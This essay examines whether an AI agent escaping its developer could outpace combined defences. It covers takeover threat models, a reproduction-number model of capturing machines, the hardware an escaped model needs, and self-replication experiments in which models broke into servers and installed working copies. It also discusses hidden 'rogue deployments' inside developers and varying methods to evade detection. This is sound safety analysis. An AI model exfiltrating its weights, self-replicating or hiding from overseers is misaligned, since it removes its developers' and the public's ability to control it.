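# Whether the first capable AI agent at large would be decisively smarter than the combined defences against it

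## The claim and what it assumes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of the world from humans. In one of the oldest imagined routes to it, the first capable AI agent to escape its developer's control breaks into other people's computers and uses their computing power to become faster and more intelligent. It then uses the extra intelligence to take over still more computers, and within days or weeks it is so far ahead that nobody can stop it. This account claims that the first capable agent at large would be decisively smarter than the combined defences against it: security teams, software makers, cloud companies, governments, and the AI systems working for them.

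Govind Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes a large enough lead in AI would let one actor disempower all the others. If that is true of a runaway agent, safety depends entirely on the agent's goals, because nothing outside it could correct a mistake. If it isn't, the quality of the defences matters too.

### Models, agents and exploits

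An AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, code and practice tasks. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the model does slightly better next time. Running the model means loading the weights onto chips and letting it process new input, which takes far less computing power than training. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares this to Microsoft Windows, which was very expensive to develop but costs very little to use. Based on a forecast of what a human-level system would need, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

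A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and, with enough chips, can run many copies of it. But running more copies doesn't change the weights. To get better reasoning, someone has to do more training or find a better way to use the existing model.

Compute means computing power, measured in chips held or calculations performed. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model behind a chatbot becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets it issue commands, read the results and carry on. An agent is at large when it operates on systems where its developer did not intend it to operate and cannot simply switch it off. It gets onto such systems through an intrusion, meaning unauthorised access, which may involve an exploit, a working method of turning a software flaw into access. A classic exploit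 is SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them.

### Five links

With those terms in hand, the claim comes apart into a chain:

1. The system starts with enough ability to break into computers.
2. It captures a large amount of compute and manages to run on it.
3. The added compute makes it much faster and more intelligent.
4. Nobody else has a system close behind.
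5. The defences, taken together, are weaker than what the system has become.

The claim fails if any one of these assumptions is false. An agent that needs captured machines to become good enough at capturing machines can never start. If it seizes a million computers but gains little ability from them, it can run more copies of itself but is not much smarter. And if three other laboratories' systems become highly capable a week after it does, it will soon face opponents similar to itself.

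The five links are not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate a probability for each and multiply them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with an example he finds implausible, in which a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. No competitor would find the trick within the same five seconds, so the discoverer would win however close the race had been. Large enough returns on added compute would therefore give the system a lead it did not start with and also let it overtake the defences. With modest returns, the system would depend on its initial lead, and people disagree about how long such leads last. RAND, the American research organisation, describes one view in which rivals imitate and catch up and another in which an early advantage in general-purpose AI entrenches itself.

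### From Good to Gwern

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument concerns how a machine might improve. It doesn't involve theft, and it leaves open how long the improvement takes, where the hardware comes from and who might try to prevent it.

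Yudkowsky supplied the speed. In *Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 essay, he compared an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to an investor who reinvests the interest. A constant investment in a bond returns a steady stream, y = *mt*. Reinvest the returns and growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = *my*, which gives the exponential y = *e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky argued that a process folded back on itself in this way should either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for an extremely fast takeoff, and that a pace comfortable for humans would be an unlikely coincidence. One reader objected that *m* can take any value and that the equation draws no line between slow and fast. That seems right. The equation describes compounding, and only measurement can tell how quickly a real system would compound. (Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this at book length; Hanson and Yudkowsky never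 settled it.)

The 2013 paper replaces the bond with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces. The first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006. Because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, its output doubled only every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to shut it down. Had the same *k* come from prompt neutrons alone, which are released almost immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI's returns on its own improvements could be "prompt" in this sense. The AI might rewrite its software, or gain hardware quickly by "buying (or stealing)" access to it, without waiting for new chip factories. He also describes a race in which the nearest competitor is seven days behind and a late surge turns that lead into a very large gap.

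The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined growth in intelligence as optimisation power (the effort and skill going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists being improved). He expected optimisation power to rise during a takeoff and recalcitrance probably to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the argument step by step in *Superintelligence 6* and said she did not think it held.

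The whole chain of events appears only in fiction. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, depicts a fast takeoff that uses only kinds of machine learning researchers already knew in 2022. A researcher starts a routine training run and leaves it unattended. Overnight, by luck, the model gains an ability that the field expected to require models at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence. It has internet access for its training tasks, and it uses SQL injection to break into a poorly made website and copy its 50 terabytes of weights there. The alarms meant to catch such a transfer do not go off. On its new server the model runs "agonizingly slowly" until it uses standard hacking tools to find more machines. It then exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to get several hundred million dollars, spends the money on cloud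 computing at $50 million an hour, and uses that compute to find a Linux flaw that gives it access to about a billion devices. Within about a week it has trained a successor that matches the best humans at almost everything.

Gwern's story is detailed enough to show what its ending depends on, and surprisingly little depends on the captured machines. Gwern concedes that a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) would need an exceedingly long time to train such a large model, and that people would shut the network down first. The system avoids this by discovering a new training method that turns decades of training into days. A much larger government AI does notice the danger, but its builders have made it slow by routing its reasoning through human auditors, and hijacked drones destroy it while the staff are double-checking its warning. Without the new training method, the escaped system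 would be an enormous botnet run by a competent hacker, which would be very bad but far from the ending Gwern wrote.

### Four meanings of "smarter"

A system is decisively smarter than its opponents if its advantage in thinking would let it defeat all of them together. Outscoring them on a test is not enough. "Smarter" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to show that a system is smarter in one sense and then argue as though it were smarter in another.

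"Smarter" can mean that each copy reasons better and can solve problems it previously couldn't. Bostrom calls this quality superintelligence and explains it by the difference between humans and other animals. Nobody has a good unit for it, and there is no agreed way to convert a model's size into it. Gwern jokes about this in a story where the successor is a thousand times larger and therefore "7× smarter", because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about seven.

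It can also mean faster thinking, or more copies, which resembles what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. These two differ even when the total amount of thinking is the same. Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, gives a simple example: someone who thinks and acts ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help most when a job divides into pieces, and they have to spend effort on communication that a single fast thinker avoids. A commenter on Grace's summary made a similar point about the history of science, estimating that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, results can't be assumed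 to grow in proportion to the number of copies.

Finally, "smarter" can mean better results in a particular contest, such as hacking. Getting better at one contest may not carry over to anything else. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) points out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at Go, worked in a world so simple that a small network can predict it perfectly. Results in a contest also depend on the opponent. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute, spent on searching through possible moves, turns an even chance of winning into about 75%. If the opponent also gets ten times the compute, the odds go back to even.

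Bostrom answers these distinctions by arguing that a system with one kind of superiority could use it to acquire the others, so in the long run the different forms have the same reach. He may be right, but the claim concerns a race against defenders who are also working. A system that must first convert a million copies into better reasoning has to survive in the meantime.

### One defender or all of them

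To get into a hospital's network, an agent only has to beat that hospital's security staff, perhaps on a night when they are careless. Staying there is harder if the software maker issues a fix, the cloud provider closes the accounts the agent was using, and other companies' AI systems search for the same exploit on their own machines.

Bostrom calls the ability to win the larger contest a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". According to the entry, the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

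Katja Grace (2014) estimates in *Superintelligence 7* that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant in the discussion thought this was too demanding, because a takeover might require only superiority over the world's armies, or a talent for stealing what others produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only for someone better at it than everyone else. He thought a company that suddenly became rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob the world unopposed. But he agreed that a very fast jump, especially one that caught others by surprise, could produce a decisive advantage.

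The same discussion also covered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men overcame millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find human allies too. He has a point about takeover, but the example counts against the claim here, because the Spaniards fought divided opponents, using some against the rest, and never had to beat them all together.

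Matthew Barnett, a researcher sceptical of fast takeoff, proposed the clearest test in 2023. He defines a fast takeoff as one in which, while humans are still mostly in charge, a single AI agent or a unified group of them quickly becomes "much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined". "Quickly" means that other parties, including other AIs, either fail to notice until too late or cannot act in time. "Much more powerful" means that the agent or group could beat all the others combined in a direct conflict at little risk to itself. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes fast takeoff as a system's growth from the capability of one person to that of a civilisation in hours or days. Because Barnett's definition compares the system with everyone else at the time rather than with its own past, a system could grow a thousandfold and still fail his test if others had grown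 nearly as much.

Critics objected to the condition that humans be in charge, since a system could overpower a civilisation run by other AIs just as thoroughly. This objection makes little difference for the first capable agent at large, because humans still run the institutions that would oppose it.

### Takeover without the claim

An AI could do great harm without passing Barnett's test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without needing a decisive advantage. An attack that wrecked civilisation along with the attacker's own machines would also not count as domination.

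Takeover does not require all five links either. Karnofsky's argument doesn't assume a great leap in intelligence. He argues that hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, could rival humanity in population and resources if they acted together, and that most of them might be running on computers people had willingly given them. He also argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI would not protect humans if the AIs on every side cooperated against them.

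In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AIs could take over. An AI has a unilateral decisive advantage if it could take over without help from other AIs. The five links are meant to establish this kind of advantage. A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate. Carlsmith also describes correlated cases, in which many AIs seize power separately, over a short or long period, and their combined actions leave people without control even though no two systems planned it together.

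The distinction between unilateral and coordinated takeover complicates the last step of the argument. The best defence against a superhuman AI hacker may be another superhuman AI, and relying on such defenders makes a unilateral takeover harder but leaves the world open to a coordinated one. Carlsmith considers unilateral takeover easier to prevent, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system.

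## What a system has before its first intrusion

The first link in the chain is that the system starts with enough ability to break into computers. This is a serious problem for the usual story, even though it sounds like the least demanding of the five links. In that story, the agent becomes formidable by capturing a great many computers, but it has captured none when it attempts its first break-in. It has only the ability it gained in training and the hardware it is running on. If those aren't enough, the break-in fails and the agent gains no extra computing power to grow stronger with.

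An advantage that comes from captured compute cannot explain why the first capture succeeds. This is easy to overlook because people discussing takeover tend to picture the system at its peak. Someone who expects the agent to be decisively smarter may say that it would get past a cloud provider's security by being far more intelligent than the security staff, and that the extra intelligence would come from the provider's computers. Each statement is sensible alone, but together they are circular, because the agent would have to get past the security before it could use those computers.

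Gwern's story doesn't make this mistake. Its escaped model captures its first machines by methods that a competent human hacker could have used.

The objection defeats one version of the claim, in which the agent starts decisively ahead because of compute it has yet to capture. An agent could still start ahead if training had produced a model far better than any other. But that training would have happened on the developer's chips, so unless the agent has destroyed the original weights, the developer still has them and far more hardware than the agent to run them on.

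An agent that starts weak can still become strong, because even a small first gain can compound. The combined defences may be formidable, but not every computer has all of them, and the agent can choose a neglected one. Two experiments on poorly defended machines succeeded without needing a model smarter than the world's defenders. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), open-weight models copied themselves onto servers that each had one simple flaw and no layers of defence. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) used an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, or GPU. In seven days it spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a test network full of common flaws.

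### When small captures add up

Whether an agent can grow from weak targets depends on how fast it can use each captured machine to capture others and how long it keeps control of each one. A simple model makes this precise. Its round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

If each captured machine yields *c* new machines per day, and defenders take *T* days to find and remove the agent from it, then each machine yields *R* = *c* × *T* new ones in total.

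Suppose the agent holds 100 machines, keeps each for 5 days, and uses each to capture an average of 0.15 more a day. *R* is then 0.75. The 100 machines yield 75 more, those yield about 56, those about 42, and so on until the agent has none left. By then it will have held about 400 machines in all, because the series sums to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.75).

If the agent were twice as skilled and its capture rate were 0.3 a day, *R* would be 1.5, and the number of machines it held would grow exponentially instead of falling to zero. The first 100 machines would capture 150, those would capture 225, and the tenth generation would have about 5,800. If each machine makes its captures evenly over its five days, a generation takes two and a half days on average, and the tenth arrives after about 25 days.

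Then the defenders cut the holding time to 2 days. *R* falls to 0.6, so the 5,800 machines lead to about 3,500 new captures, then 2,100, and so on. The agent still captures roughly 8,700 more machines before the outbreak ends. But the defenders have reversed the trend just by noticing captured machines sooner, without blocking any intrusions. At this capture rate, any holding time below three and a third days would have made the outbreak shrink.

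Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases, and several researchers have carried it over to AI. *AgentWorm* (2026), which concerns malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, divides the rate of transmission by the rate of recovery and expects an outbreak when the result is above 1. The two formulas agree, because an agent that recovers at a rate of one half per cycle stays infected for two cycles on average, and dividing by the rate is the same as multiplying by the time. *AgentWorm* also holds that any value above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak. That is too strong. *R* is an average, and if captures happen at random, a chain that begins with one machine at *R* = 1.5 dies out from bad luck about 42% of the time. (A chain that begins with 100 machines almost never does.)

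*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful. It also concerns the spread of bad behaviour between AI agents, and the threshold shifts with limited capacity, repeated contacts and failures that share a cause, so researchers have to estimate it for each deployment and can't take it from a benchmark. The same caution applies to break-ins, because a model's success rate against test servers is evidence about *c* but not about *T*, which depends on how alert the owners of real machines are.

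So far, captured machines have not made the agent better at capturing more, though that improvement was supposed to make it unbeatable. Suppose they do, but only once it has taken 1,000 of them. The agent with *R* = 0.75 takes 400 and disappears, so it never gets the benefit. Captured machines can speed up the agent's growth only if *R* already exceeds 1 with the ability it starts with.

However, the agent would cross the threshold on its own if the first 100 machines raised the capture rate by more than a third, from 0.15 a day to above 0.2. A hundred ordinary office computers seem unlikely to raise it much, since most lack the chips to run a capable model, but a hundred well-equipped AI servers might.

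*R* also changes as the agent succeeds. The easiest targets go first, which lowers *c*. Each break-in gives someone another chance to examine a compromised machine, work out the method and publish a fix that protects machines the agent has not reached. Once people know what to look for, they also find the agent faster, which lowers *T*. An agent that varies its methods, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built does, makes the fixes less useful, so defenders may not always win. But *R* will usually be higher in the first quiet week than after the attack makes the news.

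The agent could try to avoid attention. Suppose each machine it holds lets it capture only 0.05 more a day, but it hides well enough to keep each one for 60 days. *R* is then 3, twice that of the noisy agent, but its holdings double only about every fifteen days, compared with every four for the noisy agent. Caution makes its growth harder to stop but also much slower. That is a serious disadvantage for a system that is supposed to outpace everyone before they can react, because other people's models improve in the meantime.

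### Copies instead of superior intelligence

Karnofsky's argument in the Cold Takes essay, that human-level AIs could win on numbers alone, looks like a way around all this.

Karnofsky gets his estimate of several hundred million copies by dividing the compute needed to train the first human-level system by the compute needed to run one copy. He assumes that training takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is a little over 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. He compares this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more cheaply, each of which would add to their number.

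The division is correct. The published dispute over arithmetic was about the price. An early response to Karnofsky estimated that a 10^30 FLOP training run would cost more than the net wealth of the whole world, but a reader found an error in the calculation. At the 2021 price of about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, the run would cost $10 trillion, around a tenth of the world's annual output. That price doesn't refute the copies argument, though very few could have paid it.

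The inputs to this calculation are much less certain than the arithmetic. Karnofsky took them from *Biological Anchors*, a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that human-level AI arrives in about 2036 and needs a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate to run. *Counting AGIs* divides the available compute by the compute each human-level system needs, and estimates the result in several ways. One estimate assumes a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, which implies chips capable of about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. It also assumes that the compute needed to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) rises in proportion to the compute used in training, at the ratio seen in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Those chips could then run the equivalent of about 7,800 human workers if one worker equals 13 tokens a second, or about 63,000 if one worker equals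 1.7.

Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, the same formula gives 230 million copies on the same chips. The estimates differ by a factor of at least several thousand, entirely because they assume different amounts of compute per copy. *Counting AGIs* calls the proportional assumption naive, and it is probably too pessimistic, because developers have found many ways to run large models with less compute without making them worse.

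An estimate based on actual use falls in between. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, which it puts at about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then divides that output by the number of tokens in a day's human work. Based on the speed of human thought, that number is about 240,000, which would give 80 million workers. Based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, it is 800,000 to 8 million, which would give between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates roughly 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

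These are workers only for tasks the model can do, so OpenAI could not have filled seven million ordinary jobs with them. Still, "millions" seems a fair reading of the evidence, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses the same word. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that developers could use the resources that trained a model to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on computing clusters of the size projected for about 2027. He adds that the speed of the physical world, or of the software the copies work with, may limit them.

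If seven million AI copies, each a skilled hacker, could work together around the clock, it would matter little whether any one of them was a genius. But Karnofsky says these copies could be run by "whoever created it", meaning the developer. An escaped copy has the model's weights but not the developer's chips for running millions of copies.

An escaped agent would start with far less compute than its developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide. An agent would have had to seize that share to match OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year.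 With developers expanding like this, an agent that captured machines at a steady pace would fall further behind its own developer every month.

The same figures also partly support the other side. The five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply, so there are millions of chips elsewhere for an agent to steal or rent. But those chips belong to many different owners, and the agent would have to capture them through the slow process the *R* model describes or pay for them.

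An agent also needs enough hardware to run each copy of itself, so at present it is hard for one to be both easy to copy and as capable as the frontier models. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) objected that people imagine cloning an AI as often as they like, when the models of the day already needed dozens of GPUs just to store their parameters. Some useful models have since shrunk to fit on one GPU, but the best have not. Guan and colleagues used a small open-weight model in their worm because frontier models need too much hardware to be copied along with it.

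### Three places to start

What a system has before its first intrusion depends on where it is running. Discussions of "escape" often conflate a copy running outside the developer with no hardware of its own, a group of agents working on the developer's hardware with internet access, and an unauthorised group of agents hidden inside the developer.

The copy with no hardware is closest to the traditional story, and the circularity objection applies to it in full. Somebody has to give it its first computer, or it has to arrange one before it leaves. In an appendix to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how it might then expand. A single AI hacks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and starts making money, and the allies rent more and more servers for it. From outside, the operation might look like a small trading firm that rents a lot of servers.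 This route relies less on break-ins than Gwern's, and *R* could stay low if the money came in quickly enough.

Karnofsky was describing a world in which people had deliberately limited human-level AI to a small share of the available computers. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In 2026, however, much of the available computing power is already in use. Developers are competing for chips, and in May Epoch AI put the year's rise in the price of a GPU-hour at about 30%. An escaped copy would have to outbid paying customers or take machines that somebody is using, and a customer whose expensive chips suddenly slow down is likely to ask why.

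Agents that run on the developer's hardware, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did, start in a much better position. The developer already supplies their compute, so they don't have to capture any before they attack, and the circularity objection barely applies to their first break-in. They can also fail repeatedly, because when a hospital or a software company cleans its machines, the agents lose only those machines and keep running on the developer's hardware.

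The *R* model shows how much that helps. Suppose such agents capture 20 outside machines a day directly, keep each for 5 days, and each captured machine leads to the capture of 0.15 more a day. *R* is then 0.75, so an agent that could run only on captured machines would eventually die out. With the constant supply of new ones, the number held levels off at 400. If the developer shuts the agents down, the supply stops and the 400 dwindle away. So these agents have the use of great resources, but the developer can take them away. By the definition used for the claim, they are not fully at large until they have copies somewhere the developer cannot simply switch off, and to set those up they would again have to find hardware.

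An unauthorised group of agents inside the developer might not need to break in, because agents that do a company's programming and run its experiments already have access to many of its computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls such a group a "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), meaning agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies monitored those models.

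METR concluded that agents inside these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find and remove them, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The pilot may have missed some unflattering facts, because the companies could redact what they had shared or withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Its distinction between starting a rogue deployment and keeping one running is still useful.

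Even a small group could have a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips to run models in 2025. One percent of that is 4,800 chips, enough to run about 70,000 digital workers at the central estimate. An agent starting from a stray web server would need a long run of successful break-ins to collect as much, so a takeover that begins inside the developer deserves more attention than it gets in the traditional story.

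The hidden group would struggle to keep what it has. Karnofsky imagines AIs creating lasting "fakery" that makes a company's servers appear to be doing profitable work while they serve as the AIs' headquarters. To keep that up, 70,000 digital workers would have to keep disguising their activity from the people who own the building, pay the electricity bill and ask about delays to their experiments.

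## Taking over computers and running on them

To run on a computer it has taken over, an agent needs its weights, enough chip memory to hold them, fast connections between chips if one chip is too small, and time to work before somebody notices. A hospital's booking server may be easy to break into but useless for this purpose, because it has no chips that can handle a large model.

An agent running on an open-weight model can easily get a copy of its weights, because anyone can download them. Developers of the leading closed models guard the machines that hold the weights, so an agent running on one of those models would have to get a very large file past the developer's security. Sending half a terabyte takes about eleven hours at 100 megabits per second, a decent home upload speed, and about seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second, which a data centre can easily supply.

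### Housing a trillion parameters

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers stored in its weights file. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Engineers can round them to 4 bits each, usually with a small loss of quality, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes (GB). Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for a model of this size. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger. In an August 2025 analysis of gaming hardware, Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which makes 540 GB.

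Besides the weights, the chips must hold the cache, a running record of the text the model has read, which grows with the length of the job. For the small models in its analysis, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for the supporting software. Agents read much more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI's newer measure of chip performance assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At the earlier rate, one such agent would need more than 200 GB of cache, although many newer models store the cache far more compactly.

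The table compares four places where the example model might try to run. The memory figures for the data-centre chips come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Hardware | Chip memory | Room for 540 GB of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | No. The weights alone would fill 17 of these cards |
| Server with eight Nvidia H100s | 640 GB | Yes, with 100 GB left for cache |
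| Server with eight Nvidia B200s | 1,440 GB | Yes, with 900 GB left |
| Rented cluster of 16 eight-H100 servers | 10,240 GB | Yes, one copy on each server |

Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s in May 2026 at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs $175,000 to $280,000 a year, and the cluster costs $2.8 million to $4.5 million. A competent criminal could afford the server. An agent that means to steal its hardware faces a harder condition, because it must break into one of these servers, and most machines on the internet are nothing like them.

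### Why a million home computers are not a data centre

An agent would find it hard to make up the difference by hijacking more computers. A million of them contain a great many chips, but it is difficult to get those chips to work on the same thought.

To produce each token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the part that does the arithmetic. HotHardware's *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute* (2026) notes that the speed of this transfer often limits AI systems more than the arithmetic does. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight of them could read the whole 540 GB about 50 times a second. Many large models run faster by using only some of their parameters for each token, but the rest still have to stay in memory because the next token may need them.

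The eight chips also swap partial results constantly. Nvidia's links inside a server carry 900 GB a second for each chip, according to the datasheet quoted in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running models, exchanges data at 600 GB a second within a rack of 128 chips and at 200 GB a second across a group of 2,048, Tom's Hardware reports. A home internet connection uploading at 100 megabits a second carries 0.0125 GB a second, about 72,000 times less than the Nvidia link.

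Suppose an agent spreads the example model over 20 hijacked gaming computers, each with a 32 GB card and a twentieth of the model's layers. Every token has to pass through all 20 in turn. Little data is sent at each step, but a trip between two homes might take 30 milliseconds, so network delay alone would add up to 0.6 seconds per token. At that pace, the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that Epoch AI counts as a day's human work for GPT-5 would take between five and a half days and eight weeks, and the agent would think more slowly than the people looking for it. If the computers instead split every layer between them, as chips in a server often do, they would have to exchange results twice per layer, and with 60 layers each token would take 3.6 seconds.

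Home computers also go to sleep. If each of 20 computers is on 90% of the time, all 20 are on together only 12% of the time.

Engineers have partial solutions to these problems. Spare machines can replace missing ones, and a small model can predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single pass. The group can also interleave the work of many agents, which keeps every card busy and raises total output but doesn't speed up any one agent. A million such computers would therefore form 50,000 groups, each running multiple slow agents, or else run a million fast copies of a much smaller model. These figures assume that every computer has a top-end gaming card, which few households own.

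Even inside data centres, a chip's raw arithmetic is a poor guide to how well it can run agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. According to the Russian report, Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of that capacity by mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic. The index measures potential, and when Epoch AI checked it by running a real model, Kimi K3, one of these chips delivered about half the predicted output. So the machines most worth capturing are new, expensive and a minority even of AI chips, and their owners have good reason to watch them.

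### Experiments in self-replication

After finding a suitable machine, an agent still has to install itself and keep running there. Researchers first tested the skills this requires separately. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, scored models on obtaining resources, getting weights out, setting up on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task. In the same year, Pan and colleagues gave an older open-weight model direct access to a target machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Neither test covered the whole sequence from breaking into a machine to running a working copy on it.

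Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by giving an agent a single instruction, to break into a web server and install a running model on it, with no human help after that. They tested four open-weight Qwen models, and three copied themselves. Six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so their task was to install the largest Qwen model instead. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages here leave out runs in which the model declined the task. Those were sometimes the majority, as with the largest Qwen model, which declined 77 of its first 124 runs.

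| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never left a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs.

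On these easy targets, getting a copy running was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took over all 36 servers it attacked but got a copy running on only two of them. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 got a copy running on 29 of 36. Lack of skill at installing a model was an obstacle in 2025, but it would be unwise to count on that now.

The copies could also copy themselves. When the researchers started new runs from successful installations of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. With a 6 to 9% chance of success per attempt, a copy needs an average of 11 to 17 attempts to produce one successor, which corresponds to an *R* of 1 in the earlier model. Since a successful replication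 took 30 to 60 minutes, a copy might make that many attempts in a day.

The agent would still need to find computers it could copy itself onto. Air and colleagues gave the model the address of every target and made sure each had suitable chips. They write that outside the test, the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have such chips and can be reached and broken into. The test servers were also easy targets, with no layers of defence and with login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. The results are good evidence that a model can do the technical work of moving to another server, but they only weakly indicate how often it would have the opportunity.

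Air and colleagues argue that defenders would struggle to keep up, citing the security firm Mandiant's median detection time of 10 days for intrusions in 2024. That figure covers all kinds of intrusion, many of which produce little noticeable activity. Copying a model requires transferring tens of gigabytes or more, and running it keeps an expensive chip busy, so it may be detected in less than 10 days. But large transfers and busy chips are normal at AI companies, and the models in the study varied their methods from run to run, which would make a simple alarm less useful.

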